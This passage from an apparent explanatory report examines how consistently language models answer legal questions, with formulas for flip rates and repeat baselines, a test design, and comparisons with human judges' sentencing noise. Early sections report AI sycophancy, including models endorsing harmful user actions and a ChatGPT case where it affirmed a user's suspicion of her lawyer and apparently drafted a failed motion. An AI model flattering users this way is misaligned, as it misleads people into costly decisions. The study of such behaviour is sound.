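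Developers also use models to grade answers during training, and the grading instructions can make the trained model agree with users too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with graders that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, which they chose because these were likely to reward agreement. This model inappropriately agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than one whose graders played these values down.

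Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. The profiles were not about law, but the result is relevant to Cho and colleagues' concern about inferred roles. For example, an assistant that remembers its user manages rental property might lean toward landlords without being asked.

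Some models also seem to agree with whatever material they receive, whoever it comes from. Molfetta and colleagues suggest this is one reason models accepted altered EU laws. They base this on the fact that some models resisted the alterations better when asked to pick out an incorrect answer.

Training can also reduce the tendency. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented conversations in which users pressed for agreement about their relationships. Its rate of sycophancy in relationship advice was half that of Opus 4.6, and the rate fell in other areas too. Other parts of the training also changed, so the invented conversations may not explain the whole drop.

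### Arguing for a client and advising one

Lawyers are supposed to take their client's side, and a model should do the same for a user who asks for an argument. But it shouldn't favor the user when asked what the law is or how a court would rule. Suppose the landlord's lawyer uses a model in the dispute over the burned counter.

| The lawyer's request | Should the answer favor the landlord? |
|---|---|
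| "Write our best argument for keeping the deposit" | Yes |
| "Who is likely to win?" | No |
| "Summarize the evidence on both sides" | No |
| "Should we accept the tenant's offer?" | It should serve the landlord's goals, but with an honest estimate of the chances |

A flattering answer to the last question can cost the landlord money. Suppose the tenant offers to settle for $700 of the $1,200 deposit and has a 70% chance of winning the full amount at a hearing. The hearing would cost the landlord $840 on average, even before any fees, so the offer is worth accepting. If the model favors the landlord and puts the tenant's chance at 30%, the hearing appears to cost only $360 on average, and the landlord refuses the offer.

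An honest estimate also improves advocacy. The injured factory worker had a winning claim, but it wasn't the one he believed in, so a lawyer who argued the worker's theory out of loyalty would have served him badly.

Many requests don't make clear whether the user wants an argument or an assessment. "Do I have a case?" could be a request for either. A model can give both if it labels them, for example by setting out the best argument for the tenant, followed by an assessment that a court would probably reject it. Without labels, a reader may mistake a one-sided text for a neutral one.

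Unwarranted support can also make people less willing to settle. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in *Science* that tested how 11 models responded to personal conflicts. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions were harmful or illegal. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were up to 28% less willing to apologize or try to resolve the conflict.

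*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found a more reassuring result across a broad set of decisions. The model's wording was measurably sycophantic, but its advice brought people's choices closer together and made them more accurate where a correct answer existed. The paper says sycophancy may do more harm in decisions tied to a person's identity. A bitter dispute with a landlord or employer may resemble the personal conflicts in the *Science* study more than it does an ordinary decision task.

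A lawsuit against OpenAI describes a conversation in which ChatGPT went from advising a user to advocating for her. According to Stanford Law School's account, the woman had settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life and later wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer refused because she had signed a release. She showed ChatGPT his letter and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it said yes. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion, which the court denied. According to Nippon's complaint, ChatGPT had drafted the motion.

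## How should the consistency of legal judgments be measured?

A good test runs every version of a case several times, compares the effect of each variation with how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same, and checks whether changed answers moved in the right direction. None of the legal studies described so far appears to do all three. Most of the methods come from 2026 research on model graders, which tested few or no lawsuits.

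### Agreement on a single question

Suppose the oven contract lets the bakery cancel if delivery is "unreasonably late", and a model rules for the bakery with probability *p* each time it is given the dispute. The tester can see the model's answers but not *p* itself.

| Measure | Formula | Value if *p* is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Runs with the most common answer ÷ all runs | About 70% over many runs |
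| Pairwise agreement, the chance that two runs agree | p² + (1 − p)² | 58% |
| Repeat baseline, the chance that two runs differ | 2p(1 − p) | 42% |
| Flip rate between two versions, if the bakery wins the second with probability *q* | p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) | 50% if *q* is 50% |

Measured stability is too high when there are few runs. A model that decides by coin toss has a true stability of 50%, but in five runs one answer must appear at least three times, so the measured figure averages 69%. With 20 runs it averages 59%.

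Pairwise agreement avoids this problem if the tester compares each run only with other runs. Twenty runs that split 14 to 6 form 190 pairs, of which 106 agree, or 56%. Putting 14/20 into the formula gives a higher figure, 58%, because the formula also compares each run with itself.

An average consistency score can hide large differences between questions. When Yagubyan repeated grading tasks 50 times, many tasks got the same verdict every time, while the verdicts on others were split almost evenly.

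### How many runs does it take to see both answers?

Some studies report the share of questions on which a model gave both answers at least once. For a question with two possible answers, the chance of seeing both in *n* runs is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The two subtracted terms are the chances that every run favors one side or that every run favors the other.

| How often the model favors one side | 2 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs |
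|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 95% | 10% | 23% | 64% |
| 80% | 32% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

A model that favors one side of a question 95% of the time will give both answers, and so look unstable, in about 64% of 20-run tests but only 23% of 5-run tests. Published instability rates are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same number of runs or report how often each question got each answer. Those counts make it possible to estimate what a shorter test would have found. If one of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions split 19 to 1, five of its 20 runs chosen at random would include both answers 25% of the time, compared with 87% for a 14 to 6 split. The overall share of unstable questions isn't enough for this estimate, because it doesn't show how evenly each question split.

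Even if a model gives the same answer 20 times, the other answer could still have a probability of up to about 14%. A tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that appears 5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of runs to test the effect of varying the configuration. For each contract statement, they compared twelve identical requests with twelve whose configuration varied. The share of statements on which Claude Sonnet 5 answered unanimously was 20 percentage points lower when the configuration varied, with a 95% interval of 7 to 37 points. Comparing one identical repeat with twelve varied requests would have exaggerated the difference.

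### Changes that should and should not matter

*Which Changes Matter?*, by Chen and colleagues, offers the most systematic way to sort edits to a legal case, grouping them by the part of the judgment they target.

| Part of the judgment | Edits that should not change it | Edits that should |
|---|---|---|
| Governing law | A reference to a similar statute that doesn't apply | Facts that turn a theft into a fraud |
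| Facts | New wording or immaterial details | A larger sum, a worse injury, or negligence instead of intent |
| Exceptions and conditions | – | Self-defense or voluntary surrender |
| People and procedure | The defendant's gender or the level of the court | – |
| Conclusion | An instruction to reach a certain verdict | – |

The researchers also built 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases. Each pair consists of a case and an edited version, both labeled with the statutes that apply. In one bribery case, the edits include a voluntary surrender, which makes another article of China's criminal code apply.

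Let *f(x)* be the model's answer to the original case and *f(τ(x))* its answer after an edit *τ*. The two main measures are:

Invariance = share of irrelevant edits for which f(τ(x)) = f(x)

Change alignment = share of material edits for which f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x)

The second formula counts any change, whether or not it is correct. A model would score 100% for change alignment even if it applied the ten-day clause backwards, ruling against the bakery when the oven was fourteen days late and for the bakery when the oven was seven days late.

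Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues correctly state that the new answer must equal *y_τ*, the correct answer after the edit. Their "statute correctness" score applies this condition by requiring an exact match with the updated list of statutes, and GPT-5.2 scored 69%. Their appendix also describes the reported alignment scores as averages over cases whose labels should change, so the flaw may affect only the formula.

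That condition still rewards the model described earlier that always finds for the defendant, since Denton should win after the edit. A better measure, on which that model scores zero, requires both answers to be right:

Legal sensitivity = share of material edits for which f(x) = y and f(τ(x)) = y_τ

Here *y* is the correct answer to the original case.

Counting every changed verdict can give a much higher score than counting only changes in the right direction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had a small model grade 493 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair written to meet a requirement and the other to violate it. The verdict changed in the right direction in 186 pairs (38%) and in the wrong direction in 88, so counting every change would give a score of 56%.

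### Did the flip make the answer better or worse?

The corrective flip rate is the share of initially wrong answers that change to right ones, and the corrupting flip rate is the share of initially right answers that change to wrong ones. These rates are *c* and *k*, respectively, in Lee's formula for objections.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 cases right, and a rewording corrects eight of its wrong answers and corrupts eight of its right ones. Accuracy stays at 80%, although 16 answers have changed. The corrective rate is 40% (8 of 20) and the corrupting rate is 10% (8 of 80). In tests with *perturber* (2026), a tool for making small edits to text, swapping easily confused words hardly changed any model's accuracy on a set of science questions, but it changed about 50 of each model's answers.

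Consistency rates can be based on very few cases. Chen and colleagues report how often misleading text turned a right answer wrong. In one such test of their own system, only 4 of 38 answers were right to begin with, and two of those four became wrong, which gives the reported rate of 50%.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) also varies the user's message depending on whether the model's first answer was right. If it was right, the user objects without giving any new information. If it was wrong, the user supplies relevant evidence. A model that never changes its answer does well on the first test but fails the second.

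For a hard case without an agreed answer, the tester can still report how often the verdict flipped and what caused it.

### Subtracting the flips that would have happened anyway

If 12% of a model's verdicts flip when a tester rewords the cases, and 8% flip when the tester sends the same text twice, rewording accounts for only 4 of the 12 percentage points. A test without repeats would attribute all 12 to rewording. With 100 cases, even the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error would be about 8 points if the two counts were independent.

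Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built a test around this subtraction. They had 25 models grade 880 items, for example by deciding whether a statement was accurate. Each model received each item four times, twice under each of two wordings of the instruction. Their score is:

ΔJSS = agreement between wordings − agreement between identical repeats

In the example above, that is 88% − 92%, or −4 points. Averages in the study ranged from −3.4 points for choosing the more relevant of two passages to −18.1 for rating summaries on a five-point scale. Merging the summary ratings into "high" and "low" removed 59% of the effect, which fits the earlier point that small shifts show up less in two-way verdicts than in numbers.

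Both versions need repeats. In the first section's example, the bakery won 80% of runs under one owner's name and 60% under another, and the two versions differed in 44% of comparisons. The 12-point excess given there used only the first version's repeat baseline of 32%. The second version's baseline is 48%, which would make the excess −4 points. Using the average of the two baselines, 40%, gives an excess of 4 points. This is the square of the shift in the bakery's chances:

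Excess flips = (p − q)² = (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04

A shift of 20 points in a party's chances therefore adds only 4 points to the flip rate. Comparing the win rates directly is a better way to measure bias. The overall excess also doesn't show how the effect is distributed across cases. In the example with 12% and 8%, rewording might completely reverse the outcome in 4% of cases, or it might lower the bakery's chances from 100% to 60% in a quarter of cases.

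Subtracting a model's agreement across wordings from its agreement on repeats can make an inconsistent model look insensitive to wording. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the summary-rating task directly to Claude Haiku 4.5, its ratings matched 99.8% of the time on repeats and 79.2% across wordings, a difference of 20.6 points. When they ran the model inside an agent program, the figures were 68.4% and 56.0%. The difference shrank to 12.4 points even though both kinds of agreement had fallen. The researchers therefore don't interpret the difference when agreement on repeats is below 90%. Agreement on hard legal cases could easily fall below that level, and a tester would then need to run each version more times to compare the win rates.

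Making a model more consistent on identical requests can also make it more sensitive to wording. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) lowered the temperature of a Qwen model from 1 to 0. The chance that two identical requests would get different verdicts fell from 35% to 0.6%, but their measure of how much verdicts depended on wording rose nearly fivefold. One likely reason is that a temperature of 0 turns slight leanings into fixed answers. If the bakery has a 55% chance of winning under one wording and a 45% chance under another, the model may always choose the bakery under the first and Denton under the second.

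Running each prompt only a few times can also make wording seem to matter when it doesn't. Two equivalent wordings, each run twice, may by chance split 2–0 and 1–1. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by labeling identical texts as different prompts. The true wording effect was therefore zero, but the uncorrected estimate was 0.041. A correction that compared only different runs gave −0.005.

Tests of whether identity affects a judgment need a second baseline, because changing a name also changes the text. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.9% of the answers changed. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1% of the answers, so the result was not evidence that the models were especially sensitive to gender. The paper recommends comparing each identity swap with a rewording that changes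 about as much text. This comparison did show a clear gender effect when models inferred people's occupations from short biographies.

### A test design in eight steps

1. Choose easy and hard cases before running any model. In the easy cases, a rule should settle the outcome and lawyers should agree on the answer. Hard cases can come from divided courts. Report the two groups separately, and don't select cases because the model under test wavers on them, since that would guarantee a high flip rate. If no judges' votes exist, disagreement among several other models is a rough substitute. In *Jagged Judges*, disagreement among models predicted which verdicts would change under pressure better than repeated runs did.

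2. Reword the cases and have lawyers check the results. The lawyers should not know how the model answered. They need to confirm that each rewording preserves the material facts, the law and the burden of proof. Machine-written edits can require a lot of correction. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, had people review records of AI agents' work that a model had altered. In one test, the reviewers had to change 14 of 16 records, although simpler edits in other tests needed no changes.

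3. Swap the order of the arguments and the identities of the parties. Include some combinations of these changes, since order may matter under one wording but not another. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their test partly because the correct option always came first when there were two candidates. A model that always chose the first option would have looked perfect.

4. Add material changes as controls. About half should move the correct outcome from plaintiff to defendant and half the other way, so that a model can't score well by always favoring one side.

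5. Run every version equally often and in mixed order. If all the originals run in March and all the edited versions in April, an update to the model could look like an effect of the edits. Two runs of each version are enough to estimate an average baseline over many cases, but a claim about one case needs dozens. The tester should use the same software as the model's users, given the results for Claude Haiku 4.5.

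6. Record refusals and unreadable replies separately. They are not verdicts, so counting them as flips would exaggerate the effect. Dropping them silently could hide a difference between versions.

7. Calculate the margins of error by case, as explained below. Decide in advance which comparisons matter most and how small an effect would be too small to matter.

8. Publish the number of answers for each side in every version of every case. Other researchers can then calculate any of the measures above.

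With 200 disputes, the six versions from the first section and five runs of each version, this design needs 6,000 answers per model. Combining order swaps with rewordings would require more answers.

Those 6,000 answers are not independent, because all 30 answers to each dispute share its facts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to adjust the margin of error for such clusters. If every dispute has the same number of answers, the tester can average the results within each dispute and calculate the margin from the spread of those averages. The margins for the 500 appeals cases were too narrow because they did not account for clustering.

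*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break EU law, makes this adjustment. It has 60 original requests with ten variants each and runs every variant ten times, but it calculates its intervals from the 60 originals. This may not be enough for small tests, because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the usual formulas are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items, even after adjusting for clusters. Many legal tests are smaller than that. Suttle and Lillis's simulated appeals, for example, used 15 cases.

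Claims about models in general need a similar adjustment, since models from one company tend to behave alike. *JudgeSense* tested 25 models from eight companies. The effect of wording seemed large enough to matter on all four tasks before the researchers grouped the models by company, but on only two tasks afterward.

### Comparing reasons as well as outcomes

Two runs can reach the same outcome for different reasons. A lawyer who relies on the answer needs to know if the reasons differ, because different arguments require different evidence.

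One way to compare reasons is to list the legal issues and authorities in each answer and have an expert match the lists. The overlap score is twice the number of shared items divided by the combined length of the two lists. In *From Judgments to Issues*, two runs each listed about 80 issues and shared 63, giving the 78.3% overlap reported earlier. This score needs its own repeat baseline, because a model's reasons may vary even when its prompt doesn't.

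Another method checks, without an answer key, whether a model's answers contradict each other. In the oven dispute, a tester could ask in separate requests for the agreed delivery date, the last day the oven could arrive without giving the bakery a right to cancel, the number of days the oven was late, and whether the bakery could cancel. The correct answers are March 1, March 11, fourteen and yes. If a model answers "nine days" and "yes", at least one answer must be wrong, because a nine-day delay would not allow the bakery to cancel.

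*Time as Structure* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with six linked questions about each of seven cases involving legal deadlines. The model contradicted itself in four cases. Its verdicts always matched its own count of the days, but its subtraction was not always consistent with its dates. Asking all six questions in one request removed the contradictions, but correct verdicts fell from five to four. Seven cases are too few to show that combining the questions lowers accuracy, but they show that a model can be consistent and wrong.

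### Has the model seen the case before?

A model may answer consistently because it has memorized how a court decided the case. Rewording the case may not reveal this, since the facts can still identify a famous dispute. The model's consistency score would then be weak evidence of how it handles a client's new problem.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme changed the names in their cases for this reason. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) measured how much names and citations help models pick the correct statement of what an American case decided. The strongest models often chose correctly from the citation alone, so they must have known many of the cases. But they didn't depend on these clues, since removing names and citations lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points. Some models may still have recognized cases from the remaining text.

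A tester can also use decisions published after the model's training ended, or write new disputes. Another check is to change a material fact so that the correct outcome reverses. If the model still favors the side that won the original case, it may be recalling the decision, though it may also have missed the significance of the new fact.

### Should a hard case get one answer or a probability?

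For a hard case, a model could state a probability instead of naming a winner, such as a 55% chance for the bakery under the "unreasonably late" clause. The prompt must specify whether the probability means the chance that a particular court would rule for the bakery, the share of all judges who would, or the model's confidence in its own answer, because these can differ.

Judges' votes provide one target for such probabilities. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu et al., 2024) collected votes from the European Court of Human Rights. If five of seven judges find a violation, the target is 71%. The models tested matched the votes only to a limited extent. Seven votes are a small sample, so a unanimous ruling doesn't prove that every competent judge would agree.

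If only the outcome is known, the tester can square the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the party wins and 0.49 if it loses, and a lower average across cases is better. The tester can also check whether parties given a 70% chance win about 70% of the time. Even with 100 such cases, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points.

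Stated probabilities should be tested with the same repeated and edited prompts as verdicts. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) warns that a stated "70%" may reflect rounding or the way the model follows instructions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested decision models, which report a probability with each verdict, by adding irrelevant cues such as an appeal to authority. For four kinds of cue, the typical model's probability moved by more than 10 points on 19% to 24% of prompts while the verdict stayed the same. Across most of the study's tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 60% flipped, compared with 3% of those above 90%. A low probability was therefore a useful warning that a verdict might flip, but one model reported an average probability of 90% and was right only 67% of the time.

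Whether a probability is better than a single answer depends on what it will be used for. A bakery deciding whether to accept a settlement needs to know its chances of winning. Estimates of 48%, 52% and 55% from three runs would lead to similar advice, even though the more likely winner changes after the first run. A court, however, has to name a winner. It could make the result more repeatable by averaging the estimates from many runs and applying a fixed cutoff, but two nearly identical disputes could still fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

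## Are human judges more consistent than models?

Models probably vary less than a group of human judges who decide the same case. In a 2026 study of two fictional crimes, three models gave more uniform sentences than 123 retired judges. But studies of judges mostly measure disagreement between different people, while repeated runs measure how much one model's answers vary. A court system that relied on a single model would also repeat that model's mistakes in every case.

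### How noise adds up

*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides the noise in a court into three parts, each of which has a counterpart in models.

| Part | In judges | In models |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | One judge is harsher on average than another | One model is harsher on average than another |
| Pattern noise | Judges differ in which cases they treat most harshly | Models differ in which cases they treat most harshly |
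| Occasion noise | One judge would decide the same case differently on another day | One model gives different answers to the same prompt |

Suppose two judges could each sentence the same robber and the same fraudster many times, with no memory of their earlier decisions. The table shows their sentences in years. Each judge gives the lower sentence on half the days and the higher one on the rest.

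| | Robber | Fraudster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 10 or 12 | 3 or 5 | 7.5 |
| Judge B | 4 or 6 | 5 or 7 | 5.5 |

The overall average is 6.5 years, so each judge's own average is one year away from it. If that were the only difference, the robber would get about nine years from Judge A and seven from Judge B. The robber actually gets 11 and 5 on average, because Judge A is especially hard on robbers and Judge B on fraudsters. This pattern moves each judge's sentences by another two years, and the day moves them by one. The parts combine as squares:

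Noise² = level² + pattern² + occasion² = 1² + 2² + 1² = 6

The noise, which is the typical distance between a sentence and the average sentence for that defendant, is therefore about 2.4 years. Making the judges equally severe on average would reduce it only to about 2.2 years. Comparing only the two judges' overall averages would show a gap of two years, although their average sentences for the robber differ by six.

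Bias enters in the same way. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gives this equation:

Average squared error = bias² + noise²

If the right sentence in each case were a year shorter than the two judges' average, the bias would be one year and the average squared error would be 1² + 6 = 7. Kahneman suspects that noise often causes more error than bias does.

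### Fifty judges sentence the same defendants

In the classic study, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Partridge and Eldridge sent identical reports on defendants to 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont and asked for a sentence in each case. The 20 main reports came from real cases, with names and places changed. The table covers four of these cases and leaves out fines.

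| Crime | Most severe sentence | Median | Least severe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion or racketeering | 20 years in prison | 10 years in prison | 3 years in prison |
| Bank robbery | 18 years in prison | 10 years in prison | 5 years in prison |
| Possession of narcotics | 2 years in prison | 1 year in prison | 1 year of probation |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years in prison | 3 years of probation | 1 year of probation |

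In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. They still disagreed in 12 cases after Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five most severe and five least severe sentences. More experienced judges did not agree with one another more closely.

When Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges by severity in 13 of the cases, only two were consistently severe and one consistently lenient. One judge whose average rank was near the middle gave the least severe sentence in one case and the second most severe in another. Level noise was therefore a minor part of the disagreement. Each judge sentenced each defendant only once, so the study can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise in the rest. Partridge and Eldridge thought each judge might well have a rational and consistent approach that differed from the others'.

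The experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement, because the judges knew that no real person would serve these sentences. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, add that the instructions did not mention parole, so two judges who wanted a defendant to spend the same time in prison could have given different sentences if only one of them allowed for early release. Even so, the minimum time before parole in the extortion case ranged from one year to six years and eight months. But the experiment may also have hidden some disagreement by giving every judge identical reports, since in practice different probation officers would describe the same defendant differently.

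### Sentencing guidelines and asylum claims

Anderson and colleagues studied real sentences instead. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so judges in the same office should receive similar caseloads over time. In November 1987, binding guidelines began to limit most federal sentences to a range whose maximum was 25% above its minimum. In 1986–87, before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, they differed by about 11%, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank less in months than as a percentage because sentences had become longer.

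These gaps look small compared with another that Sibony and Sunstein report. In a study where the average sentence was seven years, two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years, or 50%. But Anderson and colleagues compared only the judges' averages, so they measured level noise and missed the other two parts of noise. Their method would have found little inconsistency among the 1974 judges, because most of them had similar average ranks.

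Anderson and colleagues also did not measure disagreement among prosecutors, who could still affect sentences by choosing the charges. The researchers warn that the guidelines may have led judges to give similar sentences to defendants who deserved different ones. A model that loses legal sensitivity can become more consistent in the same undesirable way.

Level noise can also be very large. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) examined about 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges. One judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. If those two judges had heard the same applications, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them. They were the extremes, but half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average.

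### Are judges harsher before a break?

The best-known evidence of occasion noise concerns parole in Israel. According to Columbia Business School (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso studied more than 1,000 decisions that eight judges made over 50 days. Judges ruled in the prisoner's favor about 65% of the time just after a food break. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of each session and recovered after the next break. Many people concluded that judges refuse parole when they are hungry.

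Critics replied that the order of the cases wasn't random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard found that prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. This can explain only part of the pattern. Even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and every late one did not, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15% at those averages, whereas the observed rate fell from 65% to almost nothing.

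Another explanation, from Glöckner, is that judges plan their sessions. If granting parole takes longer than refusing it, and judges take a break before a case they expect to be long, the last cases before a break would mostly be refusals, even if hunger and tiredness had no effect.

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, re-examined the question using newly collected data from the same setting. They found a similar but weaker pattern, which remained when they analyzed prisoners with and without lawyers separately. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that session planning was the main cause. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so this is not an independent check. The findings make it more credible that a case's position has some effect, but hunger, bad mood and the strain of making many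 decisions all remain possible causes.

Evidence from weather doesn't depend on the order of cases. *Heat and law enforcement* found that on days with an average temperature above 90°F, American courts dismissed just under 5% fewer cases and imposed about 6.5% more time in confinement. These effects are modest compared with the disagreement between judges in 1974.

None of these court studies had a judge decide the same case twice, so none measured the human equivalent of a repeat baseline. This would be difficult to test, because a judge who recognized the case would probably repeat the earlier decision.

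### Three models and 123 retired judges

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a University of Haifa study, gave two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, to 123 retired judges and to GPT, Gemini and Claude models. Some prompts contained only the task, some added a few examples, and others told the model to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. All three models' sentences were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

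The lower variation fits Katz and Zamir's finding that models' decisions were less noisy than people's. The Haifa researchers also conclude that well-prompted models can be more accurate than judges. They acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, so they use the judges' average as a minimal standard. In their view, a model that does better than the judges by this standard must be closer to any plausible correct sentence.

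A model can be closer to the judges' average sentence than the typical judge is without being more accurate. Suppose the judges' average is eight years and their sentences typically fall three years above or below it. A model that always answers "six years" is two years from the average, so it is closer than the typical judge. Whether it is also more accurate depends on what the right sentence is.

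| Right sentence | Model's squared error | Judges' average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 0 | 13 |
| 8 years | 4 | 9 |
| 10 years | 16 | 13 |

The judges' error in each row is the squared distance between their average sentence and the right one, plus 9 for their noise. If the right sentence is ten years, the judges do better on average, although the model is closer to their mean. The Haifa argument would hold for a model that matched the mean exactly, because it would have the judges' bias without their noise. It would still repeat any mistake the judges shared, such as undervaluing the harm to a certain kind of victim.

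A model that avoids very high and very low sentences will also tend to do well on a test based on the average, because its sentences will be close to the mean even if they depend little on the facts. Two cases are too few to show whether a model raises or lowers a sentence when a material fact changes.

### Is the comparison fair?

The spread among 123 judges includes all three parts of noise, while repeated runs of one model include only occasion noise. The model could therefore look more consistent even if each judge would always decide a given case the same way. A fairer test would compare many judges with many models and vary the wording of the prompts as real users do.

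The choice of cases can also favor models. All 500 of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions came from cases in which the panel of judges had split. When one of three judges dissents, two of the three possible pairs of judges disagree, or 67%. Two runs of a model choosing between two parties disagree at most 50% of the time on average, which is the rate for a coin toss. Any model would therefore look more consistent than the judges on these questions.

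The National Law Review article on the 1,000-run tests argues that human inconsistency follows identifiable patterns, while a model's inconsistency is random and has no discernible trigger. Asylum decisions partly support this, since grant rates varied with the judge's gender and previous work. A lawyer who knows which judge has the case can therefore estimate the client's chances and prepare accordingly.

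However, Partridge and Eldridge looked for patterns that would explain why judges were severe in some cases and lenient in others, and found none. Models have known triggers that change their answers, including negated questions and objections from the user. Predictability is not always good. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* suggests that a judge whose decision is predictable before the hearing may be giving little weight to the facts. Purely random variation is also easier to reduce, since voting across a model's runs can cancel much of it.

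### How well do appeals, reasons and panels work?

Human judging has valuable checks, though each has gaps. The losing side can often appeal, judges usually have to give reasons, and the most important courts sit in panels.

Before the sentencing guidelines, federal judges' sentences were almost impossible to challenge on appeal, according to Anderson and colleagues. Asylum applicants could appeal, but Ramji-Nogales and colleagues say that review by the Board of Immigration Appeals had eroded, and they recommend making it more effective and independent. Written reasons can omit what influenced a decision, as they did for the 31 judges whose results Posner and Saran compared with GPT-4o's.

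Panels can reduce noise by combining several views, but the outcome can then depend on who sits on the panel. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recount a dispute over appeals against US environmental rules. The legal scholar Richard Revesz found that the outcome often depended heavily on the party of the presidents who had appointed the three judges. Harry Edwards, chief judge of the court that heard the appeals, rejected that interpretation.

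Discussion with colleagues doesn't necessarily produce a common approach either. Ten of the judges in the 1974 study normally consulted two colleagues before each sentence, and each had at least two years of experience doing so. They still disagreed widely when they sentenced without consulting anyone for the experiment, though consultation may have made their real sentences more similar.

### One model's error in every case

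Using one model everywhere would remove level and pattern noise but wouldn't necessarily make decisions more accurate. Suppose the right sentences in the earlier example are eight years for the robber and five for the fraudster, and the court sends every case to Judge A. Noise falls from 2.4 years to 1, because only Judge A's day-to-day variation remains. But robbers get three years too many on average and fraudsters one year too few. The average squared error stays at 6, as it was when the two judges shared the work, because Judge A's consistent errors have replaced the disagreement between the judges.

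The change also affects who bears the error. With two judges, a robber has an even chance of drawing the more lenient one, but with Judge A alone, every robber gets a harsh sentence. In the Chinese study, Gemini Flash 1.5 gave women sentences about 11% longer than men's, and a court system that relied on it would apply that bias to women throughout the country. Among many human judges, opposite biases partly cancel in the average, although this doesn't help a woman who draws a judge biased against women.

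However, a shared error is easier to find. In ten additional cases, Partridge and Eldridge gave half of the judges one version of a report and the other half a version that differed in one feature, such as whether the defendant was addicted to heroin. With only 50 judges, the two groups generally had to differ by about 40 percentage points before the researchers could rule out chance. A tester can give a model thousands of such pairs and detect much smaller effects. If the developer then corrects the bias, the correction applies to every later case, whereas a court would have to persuade its judges one by one.

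### Could institutions check models too?

A court could apply the same kinds of checks to a model by requiring written reasons, allowing an appeal to a human judge, or consulting several models from different companies. Sibony and Sunstein warn that algorithms trained on biased data may add bias while reducing noise, so regular audits would also be necessary. They also describe algorithms as noise-free, which isn't true of language models.

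Some checks may work less well on models than on people. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) worry that a model assisting a judge could introduce ideological bias unnoticed or be manipulated by the parties, and they doubt that a supervising judge can catch every problem. Their experiment tests whether a duty to reason in terms of established legal doctrine, which helps to guide human judges, also constrains models. The evidence that models often name the right authority without relying on it is a reason not to assume that doctrine constrains them.

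An appeal also needs a reviewer who doesn't share the original error. If the appeals court used the same model as the trial court, it would tend to repeat the model's bias and treat the agreement as confirmation. Using models from different companies only partly solves this, since the three that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with one another much more often than with the courts. A human judge is more independent, but only if they work through the case before seeing the model's answer.

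## What makes a model's legal conclusions more stable?

Voting over repeated runs reduces random variation, but it can make a biased answer more consistent without reducing the bias. The effects of wording, order and identity require other methods, such as averaging over several versions of a question or deleting the detail that causes the effect. Researchers have tried few of these methods on legal disputes. In one legal test from 2026, a system that combined GPT-5.2 with formal logic kept its answer after a misleading addition in 26% of cases, compared with 6% for GPT-5.2 alone.

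### Voting over repeated runs

Suppose a model favors the bakery in 70% of runs under the "unreasonably late" clause. A user who runs the question five times and takes the majority gets the bakery about 84% of the time. If *p* is the chance that one run favors the bakery, the chance that a majority of *k* runs does so, for odd *k*, is:

P = Σ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2

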